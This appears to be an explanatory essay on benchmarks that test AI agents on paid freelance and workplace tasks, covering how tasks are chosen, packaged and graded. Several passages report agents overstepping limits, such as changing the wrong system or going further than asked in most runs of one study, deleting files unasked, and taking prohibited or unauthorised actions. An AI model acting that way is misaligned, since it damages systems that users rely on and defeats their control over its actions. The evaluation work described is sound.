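Suppose an agent completes one of two $200 jobs for $2 and fails the other. The buyer then pays a freelancer $200 for the failed job, so the total cost falls from $400 to $202, an autoflation of 49.5%.

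This leaves out what the buyer spends on failed attempts and on finding out which ones failed. Attempts were cheap in 2025, at an average of $2.34 per deliverable, but checking them would have been expensive. RLI's graders took an average of 11.4 minutes to compare an agent's deliverable with the professional's, so one person checking all 240 of Manus's deliverables at that speed would have spent about 46 hours to find six usable ones. A buyer would also have had no professional's version to compare them with.

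### Smaller jobs from the same marketplace

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) built Upwork's own benchmark, *UpBench*, directly from the company's records, so they didn't have to ask freelancers for old samples. They chose 322 fixed-price, single-delivery jobs with verified payments and deliberately kept to simple, well-defined work. Experienced freelancers checked that each job post contained enough information, then wrote five to twenty requirements for the job and marked each one as critical, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. An agent completes a job only if it meets every critical and important requirement, and human freelancers do the grading.

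The freelancers who wrote the rubrics did not see the client's messages or the work the client originally received, so the rubrics reflect an expert's reading of the job post. The payment is still good evidence that somebody wanted the job done. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that their objective, quickly checked requirements miss things that affect a client's decision, such as polish and taste. RLI provides stronger evidence of whether a client would accept the work because it uses a professional's deliverable for comparison.

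Claude Sonnet 4 completed 39.8% of the UpBench jobs, Gemini 2.5 Pro 19.9% and GPT-5 19.6%. On RLI, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.8% and GPT-5 1.7%. Both benchmarks draw mainly on Upwork, but GPT-5's score on UpBench was more than ten times its score on RLI. The main reasons are probably that UpBench's jobs are simpler, more of them end in text or a spreadsheet, and they are graded by rubric. The harness is unlikely to explain the difference, since UpBench's was very basic and had no web access. It is therefore almost impossible to judge how hard a job is for an agent from the fact that a client paid for it on a particular marketplace.

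UpBench includes work like the Monday job. Lead generation and telemarketing make up the largest part of its 59 sales and marketing jobs. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 32% of the 59, Gemini 2.5 Pro 17% and GPT-5 7%. But the agents had no web access, so they could not look up who manages a dental clinic. A sales manager cannot tell from these figures whether the agents were bad at lead research or lacked the means to do it.

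Unlike StartupBench and RLI, UpBench let a person comment on a failed attempt before the agent tried again, which is closer to how clients work with freelancers. With one round of comments, the overall completion rate rose to 51.2% for Claude Sonnet 4, 32.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33.5% for GPT-5. Yi and colleagues did not give the agents a second attempt without comments, so some of the gain may come from trying twice.

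They also set out when such help is worth buying. If V is the value of a successful job, s the chance of success and c the cost, the expected net value of a method is s × V − c. A more expensive method with a higher chance of success is worth using when V is greater than

(difference in cost) ÷ (difference in chance of success)

Suppose a round of comments costs $20. Comments raised GPT-5's success rate by 14 percentage points, so the break-even job value is 20 ÷ 0.14, or about $143. Paying for comments makes sense on a $500 job but not on a $50 one. This assumes the gain is the same for cheap and expensive jobs, which UpBench's simple jobs cannot establish. The models are from 2025, and a newer agent that passes more jobs on its own would leave less for comments to improve.

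### Tasks that a wage supports

Freelance marketplaces miss most of what employees do. For example, government staff answer emails from the public about pension plans all day, but nobody posts a freelance job to answer one such email. OpenAI's GDPval covers this sort of work. OpenAI started with the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP, picked 44 occupations in which much of the work is digital, and had experts write 30 tasks for each, or 1,320 in total. *DAYJOB* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of long professional tasks, notes that expert graders rated 89% of the 220 public GDPval tasks as well specified.

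In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quotation for a possible customer. The agent receives the customer's request and a price list, and must find the relevant World Health Organization standards on the web. The evidence for including the task is that manufacturers pay account managers and that experts in the job consider it typical, although no customer bought this particular quotation.

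The connection with GDP also weakens after the occupations are chosen. Because every occupation has 30 tasks, an average over all the tasks counts a small occupation as much as one that employs ten times as many people. Weighting each occupation by its total wages would fix this but would not show which of the 30 tasks takes up most of the working week.

Experts grade GDPval by comparing the agent's output with a professional's and choosing the better one or declaring a tie. In February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro led with 74% (60% wins and 14% ties). GPT-5.2 at its highest effort setting scored 71%, but with only 50% wins. The two models look almost equal if ties count as successes, which makes sense for an employer who needs work of professional standard, but GPT-5.2 Pro is 10 points ahead for an employer who wants work better than a professional's.

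More recent results come mainly from GDPval-AA, a version run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Claude Opus 5 scored 1861 on the second edition of GDPval-AA, more than 100 points above Fable 5, according to the news item *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*. These scores are Elo ratings, in which a 100-point lead normally means winning about 64% of direct comparisons. Brand and Burnham write that a language model compares the agents' outputs only with one another, not with human work. The ratings show that models have continued to improve at these tasks, but they can't be used to update the 74% figure.

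High scores on GDPval are also harder to reconcile with AI's economic effects than high scores on the other benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* notes that models matched experts on GDPval soon after its release, while the economic effects of AI remained muted. Slow adoption by companies could explain some of this gap, but Brand and Burnham also fault the tasks for either giving the agent all the relevant material or leaving it to be found by web search. An employee usually has to track down such information within the company, for example by finding out which of several price lists is current or which colleague knows about a customer's special discount.

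### Past projects without a price

The tasks in *Agents' Last Exam* fall between freelance jobs that were sold and invented occupational tasks. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) asked specialists to submit projects they had already completed over days or weeks. Somebody presumably wanted this work, but the benchmark has no price or buyer's verdict to prove it. The paper counts 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, 960 submitted by specialists and 530 commissioned by the team. At publication, 323 of the 1,490 were still waiting for a final quality check.

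Sun and colleagues wanted programs to grade the work, which shaped their choice of tasks as strongly as the web viewer shaped RLI's. They consider "Design an RPG game with monsters" unsuitable because there is no fixed result to check the agent's work against. A suitable version asks the agent to reproduce an existing game in a named piece of software, so that a program can compare the maps and characters with the original. This is much easier to grade, but it is a different job, because a studio pays a designer mainly to come up with a game, and copying one doesn't show that an agent can do that.

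Scores have risen quickly. The paper's strongest set-up, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness, passed fewer than half of the easiest tasks and under 10% of the hardest. In July, Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had fully passed 30.6% of a 152-task public set. By November, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* leaderboard showed Gemini 4 Carbon passing 45.9% of 122 public tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi 3.1 Pro tied for second at 43.4%, and GPT-6 Astra passed 42.6%, four tasks fewer than Gemini 4 Carbon.

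The change of edition accounts for some of the rise. On the archived version of Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* leaderboard, which covers 147 public tasks, Opus 5.5 scores 38.2%, five points below its score on the newer set. Both leaderboards list the model, effort setting and harness under the same names. The best score on the new edition is almost eight points higher than the best on the old one, but most of that difference could come from the different tasks. The improvement since the summer is still probably real, because GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.3% on the newer set, far behind the current leaders.

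### Epoch AI's comparison

Brand and Burnham compared RLI and GDPval with APEX-Agents, a benchmark of banking, consulting and legal tasks in which the agent must work among irrelevant files. They considered RLI's tasks the most realistic in origin because freelancers had done them for clients, while experts had devised the tasks in the other two. They expected progress on all three to correlate with real usefulness, but not to show that agents could replace whole jobs.

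Their main reason is that each task arrives in one complete request. The agent never has to ask what the client meant, follow a company policy that nobody mentioned, or respond to comments on a draft. This criticism applies less to RLI than to GDPval, because freelancers often receive a self-contained brief from someone they have never met, while employees rarely work in such isolation. But RLI excludes work that depends on talking to the client, so it represents the more self-contained part of freelancing.

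Brand and Burnham also warn against treating longer tasks as more valuable. Two hours of an experienced corporate lawyer's time could cost more than the average RLI project, which took 29 hours and cost about $600. A buyer should look at the kind of work and the grading method before the hours or the score. The 74% on GDPval and the 15.8% on RLI both come from people comparing an agent's output with a professional's, but GDPval's tasks include writing a quotation, while RLI's include animating earbuds.

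| Benchmark | Source of tasks | Tasks | Human time per task | Grader | Latest leading score |
|---|---|---:|---|---|---|
| RLI | Past freelance projects, most of them paid | 240 | 29 hours on average | People, against a professional's work | 15.8% (Fable 5, July 2026) |
| UpBench | Paid Upwork jobs | 322 | – | Freelancers, with a rubric | 39.8% without feedback (Claude Sonnet 4, 2025) |
| GDPval | Experts in 44 occupations | 1,320 | 7 hours on average | Experts, against a professional's work | 74% wins or ties (GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026) |
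| Agents' Last Exam | Specialists' past projects and commissioned tasks | 1,490, with 122 in the current public set | Days or weeks for submitted projects | Programs | 45.9% of the public set (Gemini 4 Carbon, November 2026) |

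## Turning a workflow into a task an agent can be given

People who want a job done have rarely written it down in a form an agent could start from. The sales manager at the dental-software firm may have explained the Monday list once, two years ago, to an assistant who learned the rest from complaints. To test an agent on that job, a benchmark designer has to decide where it begins and ends, collect the material it needs, and make up for what the assistant knew and the agent doesn't. These decisions determine which skills the test measures, and they can weaken the evidence of demand that led the designer to choose the job.

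### Where the job starts and stops

The Monday job could start with the manager's request or, earlier, with sales figures showing that the firm has few clients in one region. It could end with the spreadsheet or with the first sales meeting it leads to. A later end point is closer to what the firm wants, but the result then depends partly on things the agent can't control, such as whether a clinic's owner is on holiday. Most designers therefore end the task at the deliverable.

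Even so, tasks vary widely in how much work they cover. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), Mercor's benchmark of banking, consulting and legal work, draws its tasks from projects that took a team of experts five to ten days. The experts estimated that the average task would take a professional a little under two hours, and 422 of the 480 tasks require only a written answer. One task is to work out a company's price-to-earnings ratio from figures in two named documents. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) instead makes each task a simulated nine-hour workday in which routine duties compete with a project that spans several departments. Failures are easier to trace in a short task, but a task like the ratio one doesn't test whether an agent can decide what is worth calculating.

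### Gathering inputs without exposing anybody

Real companies rarely share their files, so Mercor's experts acted out the projects. They took roles such as partner and analyst, and one played the customer. They emailed each other, did research and produced finished reports, leaving an average of 166 files per project. Experts then wrote tasks that an agent could do using those files.

The agent gets all of a project's files, including duplicates and half-finished work on other matters. In one task that Brand and Burnham describe, it has to decide whether leaked information counts as personal data under European law, and the same store holds files about another client and about privacy laws elsewhere. They could not say how realistic this mix of files is. *WorkWorlds* (2026), which introduces a benchmark whose company exists before any of its tasks, points out that every APEX-Agents task in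 a project draws on the same pool of files. In a real company, what employees can see depends on their job and the date, so an assistant preparing the list on 1 June can't read an email from 15 June.

*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) keeps much less of the original work. Shepard and Salimans work for Zapier, whose software connects business applications so that, for example, a new entry in a web form creates a customer record and alerts a salesperson. To protect Zapier's customers, they took only the "shape" of those customers' workflows. Language models then wrote new tasks based on these patterns, with fictional records in simulated versions of 47 applications.

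Removing private data can also make the task easier. Suppose a designer replaces every name in the dental-software firm's customer database with an invented clinic but lets the agent search the real web. No clinic the agent finds will match an existing customer, so an agent that doesn't check for matches will do as well as one that does. The designer could instead pretend that some real clinics are customers, or build a small fictional web to match the database. A fictional web makes the test safer and easier to repeat, but 200 tidy invented pages may be much easier to search than the real web.

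### Permissions and the deliverable

For the Monday job, the agent needs to read the customer database and create a spreadsheet, but not to edit customer records or email clinics. The designer can enforce these limits in software or merely state them in the request. If the database is read-only, the test can't show whether the agent would have deleted a duplicate record to tidy up.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a simulated system that they could damage. It used 69 software-maintenance tasks, such as deleting an old branch of code, and worded the instructions for each one in 32 ways. The wording varied in how clearly it stated the action, how precisely it identified the object, and whether a mistake would affect a contained test system or one that other people rely on, while the system and the correct action stayed the same. Across five agent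 set-ups, the agent changed the wrong thing or went further than necessary in between 55.8% and 67.8% of the runs in which it acted.

That rate does not apply to ordinary work, because only one of the 32 wordings was fully explicit. But it is far above anything in APEX-Agents, where agents deleted files without being asked in 36 of 30,720 runs. Much of the difference probably comes from the tasks, since an agent that only has to write an answer has little reason to change anything.

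The designer must also say what the agent should hand over, without giving away the answer. *EverydayBench* sets criteria for success and accepts any solution that meets them. In its apartment-hunting task, the agent may recommend any one to three studios, as long as it calculates the monthly cost correctly, stays under the limits and cites a listing that supports each rent and date. The agent also receives a form showing how to submit this information. The Monday list task would likewise name the columns and require twenty clinics, but accept any that qualify.

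People leave some requirements out of a request because they seem obvious. In one EverydayBench task, a user wants to buy a cabin near Asheville, North Carolina, for short-term rental and asks for a quick check of the market. GPT-6 Sol noted that the property must be legally eligible but did not look up whether local rules allowed such rentals. The task writers reasonably counted this as a shortcoming, because the market doesn't matter if the rental is illegal. If a designer added "check the local rules" to the request, the task would still test whether the agent can look up a rule, but it would no longer test whether the agent would think to do so without being told.

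### The Monday job, briefed twice

In a complete brief, the manager asks for twenty dental clinics that still take bookings by telephone in three named counties. The list must name each clinic's practice manager or owner, include a link supporting each contact, and use five named columns. It must exclude the 140 existing customers in an attached file, which is the only file in the folder.

This version mainly tests execution. The agent has to search well, recognise that "Smile Dental Ltd" and "The Smile Clinic" are the same customer, and apply every condition as carefully to the twentieth clinic as to the first. If it fails, the designer can usually tell which step went wrong.

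In the vague version, the manager writes, "Could you do the usual dental list for Monday?" The agent gets the firm's shared drive, with old lists, several exports of the customer database and a good deal of unrelated material. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, sort missing information into four kinds, which fit this request well:

| Missing information | Complete brief | Vague version |
|---|---|---|
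| Goal: what to produce | Five named columns | Eleven old lists, with a new format since June |
| Constraint: what qualifies | Owner or practice manager only | A salesperson's complaint that receptionists can't buy software |
| Input: which source to use | One attached file of customers | Three exports, one of them current |
| Context: what the words mean | Three named counties | A 2024 sales plan naming three counties, and a later email adding a fourth |

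The agent now also has to notice that information is missing, find it, choose between sources that disagree, and decide when to ask the manager instead of guessing. The test is fair only if the agent can settle each point from the files or by asking someone. If nothing on the drive explains which counties the manager means and the agent can't ask, it can meet a rubric that requires four of them only by luck.

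Pu and colleagues tested the effect of missing information by removing details from existing benchmark tasks. On MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use, they chose tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 completed at least once in three attempts with full instructions. Its success rate fell from 100% to 60.5% when they removed one detail, and to 38.7% when they removed two. When the agent could ask a simulated user questions, the rates rose to 73.7% and 80.6%. The agent unexpectedly did better with two details missing than with one, but this may well be chance, because there were only 100 altered tasks and the two groups contained different tasks.

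Vague wording sometimes did more harm than deleting a detail altogether. An agent told to use "the file" may confidently open the wrong one, when it might have realised it had to ask if the instructions hadn't mentioned a file. On the firm's drive, telling the agent to "leave out the clinics on the customer list" could therefore be riskier than not mentioning existing customers.

The two versions of the Monday job differ in both the request and the files, so comparing them won't show which caused a failure. Suppose an agent completes 80% of the tidy versions and 30% of the messy ones. To find out why, the designer would also need to run the complete brief with the messy drive and the vague request with a clean folder. If the agent completes 75% with the complete brief and the messy drive, the messy drive alone lowers the completion rate only slightly.

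### FDE-Gym and the request that misses the problem

A manager can also state a request clearly but be wrong about what would help. *FDE-Gym* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents handle this, using the work of forward-deployed engineers, whom technology suppliers send to work inside customers' organisations. Industry experts adapted 20 real projects from 18 sectors, then changed key facts to make variants, giving 95 tasks in total. The agent has to improve a working system and can question scripted characters who play the customer's staff.

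In one task, a vice president at a drilling company wants a daily summary email and a chat box for asking about the wells. Neither would save the company any money. The real problem is that an old script wrongly attributes some delays to the contractor, so every month the contractor disputes the claim and the company's credit is suspended. To fix this, the agent has to change the system that the vice president said was outside the project.

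Yang and colleagues wrote four levels of instruction for each of the 20 original tasks and kept the system, the staff and the grading the same. The lead-research wording in this table is invented, but the scores are theirs:

| Level | What the instruction provides | Lead-research equivalent | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| L0 | The problem, the rules and the scoring | A third of our contacts have left their jobs. Accept only names confirmed in the past 90 days, and never email a clinic to check. We count valid contacts. | 0.82 | 0.73 |
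| L1 | The problem only | A third of our contacts have left their jobs. | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| L2 | A vague request in the right direction | Our lead lists aren't working well enough. | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| L3 | The customer's original request, which may be mistaken | Please make the list twice as long. | 0.55 | 0.33 |

The scores start from business uplift, which measures how much the agent improved a result that the customer cares about, compared with an expert's solution:

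U = (agent's result − original result) ÷ (expert's result − original result)

Suppose the firm's existing lead tool finds 40 valid contacts a month, the expert's version finds 90 and the agent's finds 75. The agent adds 35 contacts and the expert adds 50, so the uplift is 35 ÷ 50, or 0.70. An agent that changes nothing scores 0, and one that makes the results worse scores below 0. If the agent causes a serious incident, such as taking an unauthorised action, any positive uplift becomes 0.

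Yang and colleagues then subtract a charge C for taking up people's time, so the final score is S = U − C. Each member of staff has a hidden charge per message, which rises if the agent exhausts that person's patience or contacts somebody it should have left alone. In some tasks, trial runs and days spent waiting also add to C. If the lead-research agent sends ten messages at 0.014 each, C is 0.14 and its score falls from 0.70 to 0.56. Opus 5.5's average uplift, charge and final score across all 95 tasks at L3 happen to be the same three numbers.

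Scores for the three leading models fell by an average of 0.28 when the instructions no longer included the rules, and by only 0.04 more when the request became vague and then possibly mistaken. Yang and colleagues had expected mistaken requests to be the main obstacle. They suggest that a strong model that has to ask people about the rules also learns what the customer needs. The drop from leaving out the rules is clearly large, but the further drop is less certain, because the comparison covers only 20 tasks and is compatible with a further loss of up to 0.14, and some of the original requests do identify the right problem.

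The number of resolved tasks is harder to interpret. A task counts as resolved if the final score is at least 0.8 and there was no incident. Opus 5.5 resolved 14 of the 95 tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 resolved 15 despite a lower average score. But Opus 5.5's systems reached an uplift of 0.8 on 40 tasks, and the penalty for contacting people accounts for most of the difference. The experts who wrote the tasks set these penalties by judgement, and nobody told the agents that questions would lower their score, although the customer's documents contained clues about whom to contact. For a buyer whose staff don't mind answering a dozen questions, the uplift of 0.70 is more informative than the 14 resolved tasks.

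Complete information doesn't always help an agent finish the job. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) placed coding agents in simulated software organisations where 26 colleagues each knew some of the requirements. The two leading models passed about 63% of the tests of new behaviour but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments. Giving agents all the requirements at the start raised the share of tests passed by about 16 percentage points for the two models Xuan reports, but they completed no more assignments. In FDE-Gym, by contrast, the three leading models resolved one to seven of the 20 original tasks at L1 and 11 to 13 with the rules supplied. SWE-CoWork's stricter standard may explain much of this difference, because an agent that knows every requirement can still fail an assignment by implementing one badly.

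### What packaging removes

Many benchmarks leave out clarifying questions. Vidgen and colleagues told every agent in APEX-Agents that it had to attempt the task and could not ask for help. This is reasonable when the request is explicit, but an agent that would sensibly have asked the manager about the fourth county gets no credit for it. A designer who allows questions needs a way to answer them. Yang and colleagues used scripted replies because success rates can change by several percentage points depending on which language model plays the customer. However, real people are less predictable than a script and sometimes change their minds.

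Revisions, such as the sales manager's correction about orthodontists, usually disappear too. To include a revision in a repeatable test, the designer has to decide in advance what the manager will object to, but a good first draft may contain nothing she would object to.

Company policy is easier to add back to a task. In HANDBOOK.md, a benchmark from the data company Surge AI, the agent has to follow a long policy document throughout each of 65 tasks. For example, an expense over $5,000 needs a manager's approval in a particular channel. Shepard and Salimans also include policies in AutomationBench, but they tell the agent in the request to consult them, because an unexpected document full of orders would resemble an attack on the agent. This doesn't test whether the agent remembers that a policy exists, as an employee often must.

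A packaged task is also the agent's only work, whereas an assistant may prepare the Monday list between phone calls. Microsoft's *CORPGEN advances AI agents for real work* reports that when researchers raised the number of tasks in progress from 12 to 46, the completion rate of three agent systems fell from 16.7% to 8.7%. The ORGWorld benchmark recreates much of this pressure. The agent works with nine business systems and 15 simulated colleagues, and new events arrive during the day. It must also follow a company handbook, which has 29 documents according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026). A day counts as solved only if the agent meets every responsibility and does nothing prohibited.

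Claude Fable 5.2 solved 39 of the 56 days (69.6%) and Gemini 4 Carbon solved 31 (55.4%), while 13 of the 18 models solved fewer than 20%. Fable 5.2's result is impressive under such a strict rule, but a company that used it unsupervised and got the same results would have a missed duty or a prohibited action on about three days in ten.

Later consequences are the hardest part of a workflow to keep in a task. An error in the Monday list may matter only when a salesperson pitches to an existing customer, who complains and asks for a discount. The *DAYJOB* series includes a tax case with a similar delay. A client asks whether to sell her home in October 2026 or January 2027, and the agent correctly answers that either date would qualify for a tax exemption. It doesn't mention that she will stop qualifying around the end of August 2027, so if the sale falls through, she could miss a deadline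 she didn't know about and lose a valuable exemption. A grader can catch this omission on the day only if an expert has anticipated it. FDE-Gym captures some later consequences by running the agent's system on unseen data, which in one task covers 12 simulated months.

### Tasks that go out of date

If a task depends on the live web, its correct answer can change while the task stays the same. EverydayBench measured this by saving one set of agents' answers to all 77 tasks and regrading it later. The grader checks claims against the current version of each page the agent cited, so an answer loses support when a price changes or an apartment is no longer available. The average score fell from 68.98% to 63.01% after 20 days and to 61.42% after 30.

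The tasks were much more stable. When the team did new runs of three agents 30 days apart and graded each batch promptly, scores showed no systematic decline and the agents ranked in the same order. An evaluator using the live web should therefore grade every agent's work soon after it finishes. If two agents produce contact lists on Monday, and one list is graded an hour later and the other a month later, the second may lose points because some of the contacts have since changed jobs.

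Brand and Burnham found slower kinds of decay in GDPval, whose occupational tasks often require web research. In February 2026, two of the 220 public tasks had dead links, and they expected more to follow. About 5% of tasks assumed a date that had already passed. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025 as though that period lay ahead. An agent can now look up what happened, which is much easier than forecasting it. The dead links make GDPval harder and the old dates make it easier, so the two problems could partly cancel out in the average score and go unnoticed.

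Vidgen and colleagues switched off web search in APEX-Agents and put every necessary file in the task. This prevents most such changes, but the software around the files can still change. A revision in July 2026 added connections to outside financial data. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), a study of the tools that agents use, kept a version from June and warns that its scores are not directly comparable with those on the public leaderboard, which uses newer tools and higher reasoning settings. Saved files also go out of date. A task built on a list of clinics from 2026 will always have the same correct answer, but by 2028 a good score on it will be weaker evidence that an agent can find clinics that are open.

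### How much of the demand survives

A designer who controls the files, the people and the date can give every agent the same task and repeat it next year. But the designer has chosen or invented each of these elements, so a workflow with proven market demand becomes partly synthetic.

*Introducing AutomationBench* says Zapier chose the benchmark's six areas of business, including sales and finance, from the most common patterns of use across 3.7 million companies. This is unusually broad evidence of demand. But Shepard and Salimans then looked for workflows that were difficult to set up and drew on complaints about Zapier's own agents. They also made easy tasks harder by adding irrelevant data, similar names and rules that override one another.

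The additions made the tasks much harder. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, scored 97% on a separate set of simple workflows without the added difficulties and 1.5% on the benchmark. The best model in April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7, reached 9.9%, though today's stronger models would probably do better. When given hints about which functions to use, but not the values to enter, even small models scored around 80–100%, so the tasks were possible and much of the difficulty lay in working out where to look. Neither 97% nor 9.9% is an estimate of the share of Zapier customers' real workflows that an agent could complete, because nobody has shown how often those workflows contain these difficulties.

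APEX-Agents has a milder form of this problem. Its experts could test draft tasks on leading models and then revise them, and Brand and Burnham could not tell how much less representative this made the tasks. Gemini 3 Flash's leading score of 24.0% in January 2026 therefore reflects the experts' choice of hard tasks as well as the demands of professional work. FDE-Gym keeps more of its original projects, but it changes their facts and assigns its own value to the customer's time. ORGWorld recreates more of office life than any of them, but its companies are simulated, so its scores are better evidence of general office skills than of success at a particular job that somebody has paid for.

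Designers can reduce this problem without giving up control by copying how often difficulties occur in real work, as well as the task itself. For example, if the assistant at the dental-software firm finds an out-of-date customer export on one Monday in eight, about one in eight versions of the test should contain one. If the designer puts one in every version because it makes agents fail, the score will measure how well agents cope with old exports but greatly exaggerate how often the sales manager would get a bad list.

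## Grading the finished work

An agent's score depends on who or what grades the work. Benchmarks of business workflows use four main kinds of grader: a program that checks the final records, an expert who compares the work with a professional's, a person with a rubric, and an LLM judge with a rubric. These graders suit different deliverables, differ widely in cost, and miss different faults.

### Checking the records with a program

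Suppose the sales manager also wants the twenty clinics entered in the customer database as new leads. A program can grade this by comparing the database before and after. It checks that there are twenty new records with the required fields filled in and that nothing else has changed, because an agent could add all twenty leads and also delete a customer. *CRM-Agent-Bench* lists the effects the agent should and must not have in each workflow, and some of its tasks specifically test for collateral damage or involve requests that company policy forbids.

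Programs work well for checking database records, calendar entries, arithmetic and file formats. Most of the effort goes into writing them, since somebody has to anticipate every acceptable result. Running them takes almost no effort, and identical work always gets the same grade. But a program that confirms that every lead has a job title doesn't measure whether the person is worth calling. It also can't detect that the agent emailed a clinic unless the designer set up a record of outgoing mail, and any bug in it will cause the same error on every run until somebody audits it.

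### Comparing the work with a professional's

*GDPval* relies on experts' comparisons because a program can't determine whether a quotation for medical equipment is fit to send to a customer. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) ran each model three times on each of the 220 public tasks, removed the labels from the deliverables and had three experts grade every result, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison takes more than an hour, so grading one model takes about a year of full-time work.

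Two experts who graded the same deliverable agreed 71% of the time, with half credit when only one of them called it a tie. If they had picked winners at random, they would have agreed 50% of the time. A single expert's verdict is therefore quite unreliable, but an average of nearly 2,000 verdicts is much more reliable.

RLI's comparisons are quicker. Three people independently judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as the commissioned work, and the majority decides. Each judgment takes 11.4 minutes, so grading all 240 projects takes about 137 hours. Mazeika and colleagues first tried writing a rubric for each project but found that a deliverable, especially in design, could satisfy the rubric and still look unprofessional.

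RLI reports that its graders agreed 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval, but the agents were failing almost every RLI project. Two graders who each accepted a random 3% of deliverables would agree about 94% of the time, so the figure is little evidence that RLI's graders accept the same work. When graders had to choose between two agents' deliverables or call them equal, they agreed 57% of the time, against 33% by chance. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement on acceptance to fall as agents improve. They also audited every deliverable that graders had marked as a success, which guards against undeserved passes but not undeserved failures.

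Human graders can also give too much weight to presentation. In GDPval's first results, Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, matching or beating the professional 47.6% of the time. It did especially well on layout, and GPT-5 on accuracy. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its files more carefully, including their appearance, its win rate rose by five percentage points. Customers would be right to object to black squares, but an expert who spends an hour grading work that took a professional seven is more likely to notice a badly formatted page than a wrong formula on a tidy one.

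RLI's graders are also not the paying client. They can compare the agent's work with the professional's, which may make them stricter than a client who had hired only the agent. But they don't have to use the result, so a fault that would cause trouble in a month wouldn't affect them.

### Giving a person a rubric

UpBench's graders mark each requirement as passed or failed and explain why. They skip requirements that don't apply or that they lack the tools to check. Yi and colleagues told graders to ignore qualities the rubric doesn't mention. They also told rubric writers that each check should take less than a minute or two, so a job with 20 requirements should take no more than about 40 minutes to grade.

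Grading against a list of requirements suits work whose requirements are easy to state in advance, such as a spreadsheet with named columns or a text of 90 to 120 words. It also shows the agent's developers what went wrong, which a verdict of "worse than the professional" does not. Yi and colleagues did not measure how often two graders agreed, so part of the difference between two agents' scores on UpBench could come from who graded them.

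Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) did measure agreement between graders in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, using much longer rubrics of about 100 requirements each. They used 24 tasks that junior investment bankers do, such as valuing a company in a spreadsheet and presenting the result in slides. Two practising bankers independently graded an agent's work on every task and agreed on 92.1% of the 2,464 requirements.

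To allow for lucky agreement, researchers often report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The agents met about two-thirds of the bankers' requirements, so two graders guessing in that proportion would agree about 55% of the time. For 92% agreement, kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.55) ÷ (1 − 0.55), or about 0.82. Narrow questions such as "does the total match the source?" probably explain why the bankers agreed more often than GDPval's experts. But the bankers could agree on all 100 requirements and still disagree about whether to send the slides to a client.

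### Writing a rubric for the Monday list

For the Monday job, a designer might start with these requirements:

| Requirement | Importance | Suitable grader |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty different clinics, all in the three counties | Essential | Program |
| No existing customers | Essential | Program, with a person checking similar names |
| Every contact is the clinic's current owner or practice manager | Essential | Person or LLM judge, opening each link |
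| Every clinic still takes bookings by telephone | Essential | Person or LLM judge, opening the clinic's website |
| The five named columns, in the right order | Minor | Program |
| Clinics grouped by county | Minor | Program |
| The agent emailed a clinic or edited a customer record | Penalty | Program |

"Useful contacts" would be a poor requirement because two graders could reasonably disagree about it. The instructions for UpBench rule out "Analysis is thorough and insightful" for the same reason. Published rubrics also contain such items. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected requirements for *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* and removed about 6% of them as ambiguous or impossible to verify. For example, a requirement for the "most up-to-date" information can't be checked without a date.

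Giving essential requirements more points may not ensure that an agent has to meet them to pass. *FinProBench* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) has rubrics for 20 tasks from different financial occupations in China. Each rubric has 38 to 49 requirements, with a median of 43, and typically three of these are penalties for serious failures. About half of the positive requirements are worth one point, 30% two, and the rest three or five. Forty positive requirements in those proportions add up to about 70 or 80 points, so an agent that misses a five-point requirement loses only 6% or 7% of the total. FinProBench has no pass mark, but if it had one of 90%, an agent could miss one of the most important requirements and still pass.

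A separate rule for essential requirements, like UpBench's, prevents this. In *EverydayBench*, the judge scores each part of the deliverable from 1 to 5, and a task passes only if the overall score is at least 85% and no part scores below 3.

Two requirements can also penalise the same mistake, as "every contact is current" and "no contact has left the clinic" would. Some overlaps are harder to see. A clinic in the wrong county that has an out-of-date contact and takes bookings online breaks three requirements. If the designer wants that to count as one mistake, the grader can check contacts and booking methods only for clinics in the right counties. Wang and colleagues look for overlap by checking requirements for similar wording, and their method also calls for trial runs to see which scores rise and fall together.

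A designer who writes requirements from the request alone may leave out standards that people in the trade take for granted. For example, brokers' research reports routinely disclose risks, whether or not anybody asks. Wang and colleagues collected 1,723 documents by practitioners and had a language model extract the standards found in at least 60% of an occupation's documents to form a rubric. They then tested how many standards from other documents these rubrics covered, compared with rubrics that a model had written from the task alone. In 27 specialised occupations, the rubrics based on real documents covered 99.1% of the standards and the others covered 78.0%. In 30 occupations with more familiar kinds of document, the figures were much closer, at 90.7% and 89.2%. Collecting real work is therefore most worthwhile in trades whose documents the public rarely sees.

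Before using the rubric, the designer should try it on good and bad work. The firm could take a Monday list that its salespeople used successfully and make three damaged copies: one with an existing customer added, one with a contact who has left, and one with a column missing. Under the rubric, the original should pass, the first two copies should fail, and the third should lose a few points.

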